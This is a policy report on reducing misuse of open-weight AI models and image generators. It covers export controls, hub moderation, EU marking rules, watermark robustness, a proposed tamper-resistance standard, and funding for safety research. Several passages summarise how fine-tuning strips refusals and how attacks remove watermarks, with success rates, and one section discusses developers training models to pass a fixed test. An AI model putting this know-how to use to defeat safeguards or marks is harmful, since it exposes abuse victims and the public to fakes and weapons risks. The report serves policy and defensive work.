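The government lifted the controls about three weeks later, according to the security company Corgea's *The Crypto Wars Are Back*. The episode shows that export controls can stop access to a hosted model almost overnight, and how much they can harm honest users when the company cannot tell them apart from the people the rule targets.

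Publishing a model's weights weakens export controls on it. US export rules generally do not cover information that is already public. Even if Congress changed that, thousands of people in many countries might have the weights, and each could pass them on without dealing with an American company. Controls could still cover later versions, the chips needed to run the largest models, and paid services around them. Khawam likewise argues that controls can work only at the right chokepoints.

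Requiring developers to get a licence before releasing open weights would be more effective, but it would largely end open release. An article in Just Security points out that developers would have to check the identity of everyone who downloaded a model, and that such controls do little about domestic misuse. This is a serious limitation for the best-documented harms, since a teenager who makes fake nudes of a classmate usually uses a tool in his own country.

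### The case for openness

Supporters of open models argue that restrictions would sacrifice large benefits for little security. Most governments, universities and start-ups cannot afford to build an advanced model from scratch. Another Just Security article argues that they will build on open models whatever the US does, and will turn to Chinese ones if American companies stop publishing weights. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) calls on the government to keep a healthy mix of open and closed models, so that defensive tools can spread widely, and to drop export controls that do not achieve their aims.

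The point about China is a persuasive argument against an American ban. The strongest open-weight models are already Chinese, so a rule that bound only American developers would leave the most capable open models available. This resembles the case where one developer hardens its model and most would-be offenders switch to another. It is also a good reason to apply any rule to every model offered in the United States, as MacCarthy proposes.

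This argument is much less persuasive against testing, which did not stop OpenAI or Z.AI from publishing their models. The cost of testing could still burden a university or small company. Thresholds based on computing or revenue protect most of them, and a funder could pay for testing by the rest.

The two sides also agree on more than their titles suggest. *Open Models, Closed Minds* recommends looking to the firms that provide access to models, which is close to MacCarthy's argument about hubs and clouds. *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable*, which is motivated by concern about biological weapons, would apply most of its proposed US controls only if the government found that open-weight models pose an unacceptable risk, for example through standard tests of dangerous abilities. The two sides still disagree mainly about what should happen to a model that fails such a test. Refusing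 to host it in the United States would achieve little if a Chinese hub kept offering it, but much more if both countries agreed on the test.

### Comparing the options

| Option | Who must act | Attackers affected | Cost to honest users | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering evaluation before release | Developers of the most capable models | All, if a dangerous model stays unpublished | Delays; perhaps fewer open models | OpenAI tested gpt-oss and published it; no known case of a law stopping a release |
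| Removing altered models from hubs | Hubs | People who search public sites | Some researchers and writers lose lawful models | Hugging Face removed one model and left similar ones |
| Moderating apps on hubs | Hubs and app makers | People without the skill or hardware to run a model | Some harmless edits refused | Seven of nine popular apps produced a fake nude |
| Payment pressure | Hubs that take card payments | Users of commercial hubs | Loss of lawful adult content, with little right of appeal | Civitai banned models of real people; users moved thousands elsewhere |
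| Customer checks by cloud companies | Cloud companies | People who must rent machines for large models | Identity checks and less privacy | No direct test |
| Export controls on unpublished weights | Developers | Foreign users and buyers | Foreign customers lose access, and perhaps everyone | Anthropic switched off two models worldwide |
| Ban on published models that fail a test | Hubs, cloud companies and businesses | Casual users, but not people with copies | Businesses must replace the model | No direct test |

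Moderating apps is the best first step against nudification. It affects casual offenders, causes honest users little inconvenience and needs no new technology. For models that could help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks, a government should prioritize testing before release, because the most determined attackers will keep any copy they have already obtained.

Removing altered open-weight models and synthetic media generators from hubs is cheap enough to be worth doing, but nobody has measured how much misuse it prevents. Hubs could publish how many altered models they remove, how quickly they act on reports, how many downloads each model had before removal, and how many return under another name. Regulators would have good grounds for making removal compulsory if downloads fell by half and stayed down, but the money would be better spent elsewhere if removed models typically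 returned within a day and attracted as many downloads as before.

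## Standards for safeguards and for marking synthetic media

The EU's nudification ban requires adequate safeguards, but developers have to guess what a regulator will accept as adequate. A standard, which is a document usually published by a technical body, reduces the guesswork by setting out practices developers can follow and tests auditors can check. A law can refer to the standard, and experts can then revise the details without another parliamentary vote.

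A process standard specifies what a developer must do, while a performance standard specifies what the finished safeguard must withstand. For a fire door, a process standard might require the manufacturer to inspect every batch and keep records. A performance standard would require the door to withstand a furnace for 30 minutes. For an open-weight model, a process standard might require outside testers to attack the model before release, and a performance standard might require that testers with $5,000 and two weeks be unable to restore a specified ability.

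Process standards are easier to write and suit many kinds of model, but a developer can follow every step and still release a safeguard that fails within minutes. Nearly all the standards available for AI safeguards are process standards. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. Auditors can certify companies against it, but it includes no test that a safeguard must pass. No recognised standard appears to specify how much tampering a model must survive. Companies' own rules have a similar gap. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the safety frameworks of five leading developers sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and genuinely independent audits.

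### What the existing guidance requires

The most detailed guidance on deliberate misuse is *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a voluntary document from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. It has seven objectives: identify the risks, plan for them, protect the model from theft, measure the risks, reduce them, respond to misuse, and disclose what the developer has done. For each objective, it lists practices and the records a developer could use to show an auditor that it had followed them.

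NIST's advice on testing is the most useful part for open-weight models. It recommends comparing the testers' skill, time and resources with those of a real attacker. If the testers have less, the developer should make their task easier. The developer should also consider every level of access an attacker might have, including direct access to the weights. A harmless substitute task should be at least as easy as causing the real harm. Otherwise, the testers' failure would not suggest that an attacker would fail too.

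NIST also suggests leaving a margin of safety before release, with a larger margin for severe or uncertain risks, but it does not say how large. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) asked the agency to add risk thresholds, which would have made the document more like a performance standard.

The guidance names CSAM and non-consensual intimate imagery among the harms it addresses, but it covers only models with at least tens of billions of weights. This excludes the early Stable Diffusion models that offenders favour, which are much smaller.

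NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) is also still a draft. The comment period closed on 15 March 2025. In December 2025 the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert still listed NIST as processing the comments (*National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*), and no final version seems to have followed. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the guidance five days after this second draft came out. A funder can use the practices in a grant agreement, but nobody can certify a developer against a draft.

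NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024) reviews ways to mark and detect generated media and to stop generators producing abuse imagery. It is closer to a survey of techniques than a standard because it sets no performance level for generators to meet, though Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025) calls it a standard.

Thorn launched a child safety programme with All Tech Is Human in April 2024. Companies that sign its Safety by Design principles promise to consider child safety when they develop, release and maintain generative models. Developers of generators must remove abuse material from the training data, address the risk of training on both children and adult sexual content, test the model repeatedly, and mark its output with deliberate misuse in mind. Thorn also recommends measures for data hosts, social platforms and search engines.

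The annual report by Portnoff and Simpson (2025), in *Safety by Design*, lists 11 signatories, including Google, Meta, OpenAI, Stability AI and Civitai. A company's signature does not necessarily cover every generator it offers. For instance, Mistral AI signed, but it told Thorn that it relied for image generation on Black Forest Labs, which is not on the list.

Thorn is also trying to turn the principles into a formal standard through the IEEE, the engineering body behind the Wi-Fi standards. In September 2025 the working group voted to send a draft to ballot. The outcome is unclear. The draft is a "recommended practice", a type of IEEE document that makes recommendations to developers rather than setting requirements.

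Partnership on AI's *Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media* (2023) has separate recommendations for people who build generators, create media with them, and distribute that media. Builders, including open-source developers and academics, should explain the risks of their tools, publish an acceptable use policy, and make "best efforts" to put hidden marks in the output. An auditor would struggle to apply "best efforts", and the framework describes lasting marks as an open research problem.

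### Whether signatories comply

Organisations that support Partnership on AI's framework each contribute a case study every year, but Partnership on AI does not audit or certify them. *Safeguarding Trust and Dignity in the Age of AI-Generated Media* (Leibowicz and Cardona, 2025) draws recommendations from the case studies of 18 supporters. It calls for the industry to agree on how large an edit must be before it needs a label, and suggests that organisations consider outside verification for high-stakes uses. The studies help readers see how organisations handle difficult decisions, but they are self-reported, so readers cannot tell how often the organisations follow the framework.

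Thorn has collected more evidence, but the companies supplied it and Thorn did not check it. Signatories could answer a survey or link to reports they had already published. Thorn compared a company's actions with its promises only if the company agreed.

Google said it had found and reported instances of CSAM while preparing training datasets in 2025, which suggests that even a company with strong filters needs to keep looking. Anthropic, which said it had released no image, video or audio generators, was still setting up checks against lists of known abuse images. Mistral reported that it had checked all its datasets but would not disclose how accurate its classifiers were, so readers cannot tell how much abuse material the checks may have missed.

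The totals are hard to interpret for a similar reason. Thorn reports that signatories blocked hundreds of thousands of attempts to generate harmful content and that hundreds of models built to make abuse imagery were removed from hosting platforms. Without the number of attempts that succeeded, or of models that stayed up, nobody can calculate a success rate. The totals are therefore evidence of effort rather than results, as are signatories' continuing contributions. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced a new tool for detecting CSAM and resources for other developers.

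Thorn says that adoption of origin marks across open-source releases is "nearly zero". This is the most credible finding, and it reflects badly on the programme.

### Three ways to mark generated media

A signed origin record is a small file attached to a picture, video or recording. The main format comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021.

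1. The generator's software computes a hash of the picture, which changes if anyone alters the picture.
2. It writes a record containing the hash, the name of the tool, and a statement that AI made the picture.
3. It signs the record with a secret key that only the company holds.
4. A viewer's software computes the hash again and uses a matching public key to check the signature.

The signature protects the record against forgery, because the check fails if someone has edited the picture or the record since signing. It does not prevent someone from removing the record, which is separate from the picture. A screenshot leaves the record out, and many websites discard it when they process an upload.

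A watermark is part of the content itself. In the most common method, software changes many pixels of the finished picture very slightly, in a pattern that people cannot see but a detector can find. If the watermark is good, the detector can still find it in a screenshot of the picture. Audio watermarks make similar changes to sound.

The third method trains the watermark into the weights, so the model adds it while generating the picture. The best-known example for image generators is *The Stable Signature* (Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues, 2023), from researchers at Meta and the French institute Inria. They fine-tuned the last part of a generator, which converts the model's internal representation into a picture, until every picture carried a hidden code.

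These differences matter most when anyone can download the model.

| Mark | On a hosted generator | On an open-weight generator |
|---|---|---|
| Signed record | The company adds it and guards the key | The user can switch it off; a key supplied with the software is no longer secret |
| Watermark added afterwards | The company adds it to every output | The user can switch it off, because it is a separate step |
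| Watermark trained into the weights | Works without a separate step | No switch, but further training can remove it |

Developers have no easy way to handle signing keys for downloadable generators. If a developer includes its key with the generator, anyone can use it to sign a genuine photograph as AI-made. Without the key, the user's copy cannot produce a record that others will trust.

### How well marks survive

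Watermarks usually remain detectable after ordinary handling. Fernandez and colleagues cropped watermarked pictures to 10% of their original area and still identified more than 90% of them, with fewer than one false alarm per million pictures.

Watermarks are much less reliable against people who want to remove them. In *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested RivaGAN, a watermark considered robust. Simple changes to the image removed no more than 3% of the marks, while their own attacks removed 93% to 99%. A developer that tested only the simple changes would have reported that almost all the marks survived.

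Later tests found the same weakness in newer designs. *UnMarker* (Kassis and Hengartner, 2025) attacked several leading image watermarks and reduced the best detection rate to 43%. In a public competition at the NeurIPS 2024 conference, the winning team removed 95.7% of the watermarks with little loss of image quality. Wen and colleagues (2025) tested nine audio watermarks against 22 types of attack, and none survived them all. Most of these were research watermarks, so commercial ones may do better, but companies rarely allow the outside tests that would show whether they do.

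Training a watermark into an open model's weights does not prevent its removal. *Stable Signature is Unstable* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) found that fine-tuning could remove the watermark from an image generator while image quality stayed about the same. As with removing refusals, one person can do this and share the modified model.

Even a mark that survives has no effect unless someone checks for it. In 2025 the newsletter Indicator posted 516 AI-generated items on large social platforms, which correctly labelled about 30% of them. For content made without intent to deceive, the quickest improvement may therefore come from persuading platforms to read the marks they already receive.

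### The EU duty to mark generated content

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark the audio, images, video and text those systems produce as AI-made, in a way that software can detect. The marking must be effective, reliable and robust, and work across different systems, as far as technically feasible. People and organisations that use AI professionally must also tell viewers when they publish a deepfake.

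The duties to mark generators' output and to label deepfakes both began on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), providers of generators already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, but there was no such delay for labelling deepfakes. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Like the nudification ban, the marking duty applies to AI systems, including open-source ones, so a developer that publishes only weights may not legally have to mark anything. The company that builds an app on those weights has to mark the app's output instead, but a person who runs the weights at home to make deceptive pictures will not mark them.

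The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) sets out how providers can comply. European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced the final text on 10 June, less than two months before the duty began. A provider that signs the code promises to

- put both a signed record and a hidden watermark in images, audio and video, and a watermark in plain text longer than about 200 tokens;
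- offer a free tool that detects its marks, open to the public if the public may see the output;
- keep the marks it finds in files that users upload, and forbid customers to remove them;
- test whether its marks survive compression, cropping, screenshots, and printing and scanning, as well as deliberate removal and forgery;
- make its detector work with other companies' detectors by 2 February 2027.

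The last promise matters because someone with a suspicious picture might currently have to try a different detector for every generator that could have made it.

The code sets easier terms for open-source developers. They only have to advise users not to remove marks, because banning removal would conflict with an open-source licence. The code also relaxes the rules on protecting the signing key when the generator runs on a user's own machine. Both concessions are realistic, and together they imply that the code cannot secure marks on open models.

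The code is almost a performance standard. It specifies which qualities providers should measure, including the detector's error rate before and after an attack, but sets no pass mark. Until recognised benchmarks exist, providers can use their own tests, which national authorities may review. Without a pass mark, two makers could both describe their detectors' error rates as low even if one rate were 100 times the other. In a check of 100 million genuine photographs, a detector that is wrong once in 10,000 times would label 10,000 as AI-made, while one that is wrong once in a million times would label 100.

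About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July 2026, according to the European Commission, including some that only use generators. The Commission and the EU's AI Board have judged the code an adequate way to show compliance. Anyone who does not sign has to convince the authorities separately that another method works.

Signing shows an intention to comply, but the extended deadline passed only days ago, so nobody has had time to find out how many generators now mark their output. A regulator could check this quite cheaply by requesting 1,000 pictures from each major service, applying the same set of changes to all of them, and publishing the share that a detector still recognises.

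### What an absent mark shows

Suppose that people post 5 million images on a platform in a month, that 1 million of them are AI-generated, and that 20,000 of those are meant to deceive. Most of the AI images are honest illustrations, advertisements and jokes. Honest users mostly keep the marks that identify images as AI-generated, while deceivers mostly remove them or use generators that add none. The example assumes that no genuine photograph carries such a mark.

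| | Total | With a readable mark | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest AI images | 980,000 | 882,000 | 98,000 |
| Deceptive AI images | 20,000 | 2,000 | 18,000 |
| Genuine photographs | 4,000,000 | 0 | 4,000,000 |

The platform could truthfully announce that 88% of AI images carry a mark. But only 10% of the deceptive ones do.

About 3% of unmarked images are AI-made, compared with 20% of the whole collection, so the absence of a mark is some help in judging where an image came from. It is almost no help in judging whether the image is deceptive. The deceptive share is 0.44% among unmarked images and 0.40% in the whole collection, so a viewer who trusts unmarked images is slightly more likely to trust a deceptive one than a viewer who picks images at random.

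A fact-checker usually starts with an image that somebody already doubts. If she thinks it is equally likely to be a genuine photograph or a deceptive fake, finding no mark should only lower her estimated probability that it is fake from 50% to 47%. She should treat the missing mark as only a minor clue and check the image's source, place and date.

Finding a mark is better evidence than finding none, especially if the mark is a signed record that passes its check. A watermark alone is weaker evidence because someone could copy one onto a genuine photograph to discredit the photo. The EU code includes this kind of forgery among the attacks providers should consider.

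Marks also help much less with some harms than with others. They can show that a news picture is fake, but a fake nude humiliates the person in it even if software can tell that AI made it. For CSAM, the main benefit would be to investigators, who need to know quickly whether a real child is in danger. Thorn wants companies and hotlines to say in their reports whether material is AI-generated, when they know. Since many offenders run altered open models, investigators will often have no mark to rely on.

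A funder should judge a marking programme by the share of deceptive material that still carries a readable mark. The share of all AI output that does so is easier to measure but will nearly always be higher.

### A performance standard for tamper resistance

Nobody has yet written a comparable standard for how well an open-weight model resists tampering. A short one could name the ability the attacker wants, set a score the attacked model must stay below, and require the model to remain useful for ordinary work. It would also define the attackers, perhaps in three grades by budget. The budgets here are illustrative.

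| Grade | Attacker | Money | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with ready-made tools | $100 | 2 days |
| 2 | Three specialists | $5,000 | 2 weeks |
| 3 | A professional team with its own specialist data | $1 million | 6 months |

A model would earn a grade only if every attack within the budget failed. Regulators could then match grades to harms. Grade 1 might be enough to deter casual offenders, but a model that could give serious help with a biological weapon would need Grade 3.

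The standard would also have to state which attacks testers should try. These should include at least harmful fine-tuning, harmless fine-tuning, interference with the model's internal processing, and supplying missing information in the prompt. TamperBench could provide a common starting set for text models, and testers should be free to add other attacks. Everyone would need to use the same names for the attacks. NIST (2026) published a draft vocabulary in November that sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, with comments open until 18 December. It concentrates on AI agents, so people who work on open weights have a reason to comment.

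Independence depends largely on who chooses the testers. A laboratory that a developer selects and pays may be lenient to get the next contract. Developers could instead pay into a common fund, and a standards body could assign the laboratory. Government testers could do some of the testing, at least for the highest grade. In 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as it was then called, evaluated two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. Only testers with legal permission could directly test whether a model can produce CSAM.

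Each grade should expire, because attacks become cheaper. If the cost halves every year, an attack that costs $5,000 today will cost $1,250 in two years. A grade might last 12 months, or less if someone publishes a much better attack. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that it said supports a move to continuous monitoring and updating of AI security. Developers can do this for hosted models but not for open-weight ones. An expiry date therefore doesn't protect anyone from an old open-weight model, but it does stop buyers, hubs and regulators from relying on an old result. It should also make developers more cautious at release, since a model that barely qualifies for its grade today will probably lose it while people are still using it.

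At first, very few models with dangerous abilities would earn even Grade 2, because people can easily undo today's safeguards. A model that lacked these abilities and could not easily learn them would pass, though developers might call the standard unrealistic. The standard would give developers a strong reason to work on filtering training data instead of adding more refusals.

### Training to the test

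The main objection to a fixed test is that developers will train their models to pass it. The worry has a basis in practice, since the PATCHER defence lost nearly all its advantage when the attack used a different set of harmful examples. A developer who trained for the test could earn a certificate while leaving the model almost as easy to alter as before, and officials might then trust the model more than they would have without a standard.

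The standard can reduce this problem by fixing the attacker's budget and leaving the choice of attack open. Developers would know, for example, that three specialists would have two weeks and $5,000, but not what they would try. Laboratories could keep some attacks and datasets secret, replace them every year, and publish the old ones so that others could check the work. A developer that prepared for every attack possible within the budget would have built the safeguard that the standard is meant to encourage.

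Secret tests also have drawbacks. A developer whose model fails one cannot easily challenge the result, and two laboratories may reach different verdicts on the same model. Secret attacks can also leak, and testers tend to repeat what worked before. Allowing appeals to a second laboratory would help with challenges and conflicting verdicts. To address leaks and repetition, each laboratory could report a model's results on public and secret attacks separately. If the model withstood nearly all the public attacks but failed half the secret ones, its developer had probably trained it to resist the public ones specifically, and the grade should depend only on the secret attacks.

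## Funding the work

A performance standard gives developers a target, but somebody still has to pay for research, testing and maintaining the tools. Developers spend less on these than the harm from misuse would justify, mainly because most of the benefit goes to people who are not their customers.

Suppose that thoroughly filtering its training data would cost a developer $3 million and prevent $20 million of harm. The developer might gain only $500,000 of that, through a better reputation and fewer lawsuits, so it would need a $2.5 million grant to break even. But if the filtered model also lost users worth $10 million a year to a less careful rival, the funder would have to cover that loss every year. A law requiring both companies to filter would be much cheaper.

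Özcan and colleagues describe how uneven the competition can be. Anthropic warned that its hosted model Claude Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping with weapons of mass destruction. DeepSeek, meanwhile, published the weights of an updated R1, which scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks in July 2025. These benchmarks do not measure dangerous biological knowledge, so R1 may have been the safer model. But a company that delays a release for safety reasons can reasonably fear losing users to a rival.

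Small open-source teams lack money, computing power and specialist staff, all of which funders can supply. Funders can also pay for things that every developer could use but none has much reason to build alone, such as a clean dataset. But law is still needed to make careless rivals adopt the same safeguards and to give testers permission to generate otherwise illegal images.

### Research grants

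A grant pays a team for its work whether or not the idea succeeds. Grants suit research on tamper resistance, where nobody knows which methods will last and a well-documented failure saves others time. But a funder can spend its whole budget and end up with papers and no safeguard that anyone uses.

The UK AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund is one of the few public funds that explicitly cover attempts to bypass safeguards. The UK government announced the £5 million programme in March 2025 (*Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*). According to the institute's *Grants* page, each project can receive between £50,000 and £200,000, so the full amount would pay for at least 25 projects. The fund received more than a hundred applications in the first three months. The page does not list the funded projects, so it does not show how many concern open-weight models.

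The AI Safety Fund has more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists. In December 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 projects, chosen from over 100 proposals, that would share more than $5 million. The fund had asked for proposals on subjects including synthetic content, but none of the 11 titles mentions synthetic media or the hardening of open-weight models. The forum has run the fund since June 2025, when the independent manager announced its own closure. Because the forum is the four companies' own association, a researcher who wanted to show that one of their safeguards was weak might prefer another funder.

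Philanthropists offer larger sums, but mostly for a different problem, the risk that AI systems might pursue goals nobody gave them. In *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, expected to spend about $40 million across 21 research areas. One was unlearning, but the foundation did not mark it as a favourite. Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) likewise concentrates on misaligned goals, evaluation and human oversight. Its grants run for three years and can reach $5 million, according to Tel Aviv University's *2026 Science of Trustworthy AI RFP* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute's largest grant programme, the Alignment Project, has awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in the same field. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of this, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition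 to safeguard AI development*.

A smaller but more directly relevant programme is the U.S. Department of State's *Mitigating Proliferation Risks Posed by Artificial Intelligence Enabled Molecular Models* (2026). In June 2026 it offered $4 million, in about three awards, for identifying, testing and developing safeguards against the misuse of chemical and biological AI models. Applications closed in July, so it is too early for results.

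A shortage of people who can judge proposals may also limit grants. FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, distributes a $12 million grant from Open Philanthropy to outside researchers. According to its *Grantmaking* page, it considers only people nominated by established experts, because it cannot evaluate more. This saves time but makes it harder for newcomers to get funding, including those most likely to break a favoured defence.

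### Free computing time

Computing credits let researchers run experiments that their universities could not afford. They are harder to divert to other uses than cash, and they cost the company that owns the machines less than their list price.

Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* describes the funding that most closely matches the needs of open-weight safety. The company, which develops open-weight models, gives projects up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its fine-tuning service. It invites work on data filtering, tamper resistance and worst-case testing, and says a key test of a defence is whether it works against attacks that were not used in its training. The deadline was 25 September and support lasts up to six months, so the first projects are probably still under way.

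Maiwald and colleagues estimated that one fine-tuning attack costs about $50, so $50,000 would pay for about 1,000 attacks. The same sum would cover barely a tenth of the computing contract for *Deep Ignorance*, which trained its models from scratch. Small credit grants can therefore support a lot of testing but very little work on filtering.

Public computing programmes are bigger but less specific. In January 2024 the US National Science Foundation launched a pilot of its National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers computing power, data and models. The pilot has connected more than 400 research teams with help from 14 federal agencies and 28 private partners, according to CPS-VO's *NSF Announces Funding to Establish the National AI Research Resource Operations Center*. In September 2026 the foundation announced an operations centre to run the resource permanently (GovExec, 2026).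 NJIT's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* puts the centre's award at $35 million. That money pays for coordination, training and support, and none of these figures measure how much computing goes to safeguards. The foundation could reserve a small share of the computing for teams that want to repeat other researchers' safety tests, since such work rarely wins ordinary research grants.

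### Shared safety tools

Large companies often build the same safety software separately, while small ones can't afford to build or buy it. A funder can pay for one free version and for engineers to maintain it.

Robust Open Online Safety Tools (ROOST), a non-profit launched in February 2025, does this for online platforms. It raised more than $27 million from backers including Google's parent company, OpenAI, Roblox and Discord, according to Bloomberg's *Roblox Joins Tech Companies in New Fund to Protect Kids Online* (2025). Its tools include Osprey, which helps staff investigate abuse, and Coop, which helps them review suspect material and report CSAM to the US clearing house for such reports. ROOST's *Coop 1.0* cites an estimate by one unnamed adopter, a service with tens of millions of users, that it cut its yearly spending on safety tools by about 95%. This single estimate measures savings,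 not abuse prevented.

The social network Bluesky uses ROOST's tools, according to Discord's *How ROOST is advancing online safety*. *Initiate 2026* (2026), from the child-safety industry group Tech Coalition, gives a better idea of how slowly companies adopt such tools. It describes a two-day event where engineers from 16 companies tried one another's child-safety software. Six companies tested Google's tool for detecting abusive images and got it working. Nine worked on a system for sharing warnings about offenders, but only three connected to it for the first time. These companies had sent engineers specifically to do this, and the tools' makers were in the room, so a funder should expect much slower progress from a small team with only a download link.

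For image generators, these tools would mainly help model hubs and the makers of hosted apps, since few of the apps on Hugging Face have any moderation. François writes in *ROOST in Review* (2025) that some of the most urgently needed open-source components, especially for child safety, are still unavailable.

### Prizes and bounties

A prize attracts people whom the funder would not have thought to hire, and the funder pays only the winners. Bounties work similarly but pay for each flaw reported. Context Fund's *NTIA Open Weights Response*, which strongly favours open models, argues that private companies would spend too little on programmes for reporting flaws and that governments should support these programmes.

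In August 2025, OpenAI offered $500,000 for finding flaws in gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of its two open-weight models, on the day it released them. Ten winning teams were to receive $50,000 each, according to Turkmenportal's *OpenAI announced 500 000 USD vulnerability search competition* (2025). MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025) reports that more than 600 teams and 5,900 participants took part. Teams could have at most five members, so many of the participants probably signed up without submitting anything. OpenAI still paid less than $850 per competing team, far less than hiring them would have cost.

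OpenAI's red-teaming contest rewarded new vulnerabilities, as Weedon (2025) points out in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI*. A real attacker has no reason to prefer a new method to an old one that works, so the number of winning entries is a poor measure of how much effort misuse would take. The contest also began too late to improve the released weights. A better contest would take place before release, with vetted entrants, and would offer a prize for a defence that nobody managed to break with little effort.

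### Paid independent testing

Researchers get more credit for inventing a defence than for checking someone else's, so independent tests usually need their own budget. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government funder of ambitious research, includes a budget for such tests in a 2026 call for work on cyber defence. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2026), each team that builds defences can receive £2.5 million to £3.5 million, and a separate team that attacks those defences can receive £2 million to £3 million.

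The call concerns software that AI has helped to verify, not open-weight models, and applications closed only in July. But its split of money between the building and attacking teams is sensible. An attacking team with almost as much money as the building team can hire good staff and work for months, whereas many safety projects leave testing until the end and fund it with whatever remains.

### Public procurement

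A government can refuse to buy any AI product that has not passed an independent test. This needs little new money, and it reduces bidders' fear of losing business to a laxer rival because they all have to meet the same condition.

Governments have used purchasing contracts to address AI risks only in general terms. In October 2024 the US Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to manage AI risks when they bought AI systems, and the Trump administration replaced that guidance in April 2025. Neither version required models to withstand tampering, and no published evaluation appears to show that either affected open-weight safeguards.

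Government procurement rules have little influence on developers that give their weights away and do not want government contracts, and none on nudification sites, which do not sell to governments. They have more influence on companies that adapt open models for public bodies. A health ministry, for example, could require its supplier to use a base model that outside testers had attacked to find weaknesses. That would give developers of open-weight models a commercial reason to pay for the testing.

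### Payment on proven results

A funder can also promise to pay for a safeguard only once it works. In 2009 donors committed $1.5 billion to top up the price of pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries, and manufacturers received the money only if they supplied vaccines that met a set standard. The vaccines have since reached well over 100 million children, although researchers disagree about how many would have got them anyway. No funder appears to have made a comparable promise for AI safeguards.

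The UK AI Security Institute originally planned to pay Challenge Fund winners when they finished their projects. After applicants asked for changes, its *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund* announced a switch to monthly payments in arrears to ease the strain on smaller organisations, which cannot wait years to be paid. Payment now depends on milestone reports, which can show that a team has done the work it promised, but not that an outsider would find its safeguard hard to remove.

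Any three-year programme on safeguards risks having its plan overtaken by AI progress, and the funder loses less if it has committed only the first year's money. ARIA paid up to five teams in its *Safeguarded AI* programme for three and a half months to prepare full proposals for a single £18 million award, then cancelled that part of the programme. The programme's director explained in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that leading AI systems had improved faster than the plan assumed, so building specialised ones no longer made sense.

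### How much reaches these safeguards

The total spent on safeguards for open-weight models and synthetic media generators is not known. Most funders publish only a total for AI safety as a whole, and developers do not publish what they spend on safeguards for their own models.

| Programme | Sum announced | Part for open-weight or synthetic-media safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge Fund | £5 million | Eligible; amount unpublished |
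| AI Safety Fund | More than $10 million | None named in the latest project titles |
| Open Philanthropy's 2025 call | About $40 million | Unlearning was one of 21 areas |
| Schmidt Sciences' 2026 call | Up to $5 million per project | Not among its three aims |
| Alignment Project | More than £27 million | Outside its main purpose |
| ROOST | More than $27 million | Indirect, through tools for platforms |
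| US State Department | $4 million | All for chemical and biological models, open or closed |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss prize | $500,000 | All, for finding flaws in one open-weight model |
| Thinking Machines | Up to $50,000 in credits per project | A main theme; total unpublished |

The programmes with a stated total add up to well over $100 million. Only the State Department's call and OpenAI's prize, together worth $4.5 million, are clearly devoted to addressing the misuse of particular models, and even the State Department's money may not all go to work on open ones. Total funding for such work is probably higher, because the broader programmes may include relevant projects under general titles. Still, the pattern supports the complaint in *The Open-Weight Problem* that research on these safeguards is very small relative to the risk. Funders could show how much they spend on this work by labelling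 each grant with the type of model and harm it addresses.

### A three-year programme of $20 million

Suppose a funder has $20 million and mainly wants to make open-weight text models less useful for biological attacks. It might divide the money as follows, though the amounts are illustrative.

| Work | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | $2m | $3m | $3m | $8m |
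| Tamper resistance | $1m | $1m | $1m | $3m |
| Independent testing | $1.5m | $2m | $2.5m | $6m |
| Tool maintenance | $1m | $1m | $1m | $3m |
| All work | $5.5m | $7m | $7.5m | $20m |

Filtering would get the most money because it has the strongest evidence behind it and requires expensive training runs. About $4 million would go to computing, roughly eight times the *Deep Ignorance* contract. The rest would pay biologists to label documents and engineers to build filters that other developers can use. Tamper resistance would get enough for two teams to test whether hardening improves when developers use much more computing power for it.

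The testing budget could buy 60 short tests and two long ones. A short test, with three specialists working for two weeks at $5,000 a week each and $5,000 of computing, would cost $35,000, so 60 would cost $2.1 million. The two long tests, which would imitate a professional team, would cost $1.5 million each, or $3 million in total. The remaining $900,000 would pay for about four sets of harmless stand-in data and questions, judging by the cost of one set in *Deep Ignorance*.

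The tool maintenance budget would pay a few engineers to fix the filters and testing software and help developers install them. Filters that nobody updates will miss new hazards and eventually stop working with developers' other software, but funders may be tempted to cut this budget because maintenance produces no papers.

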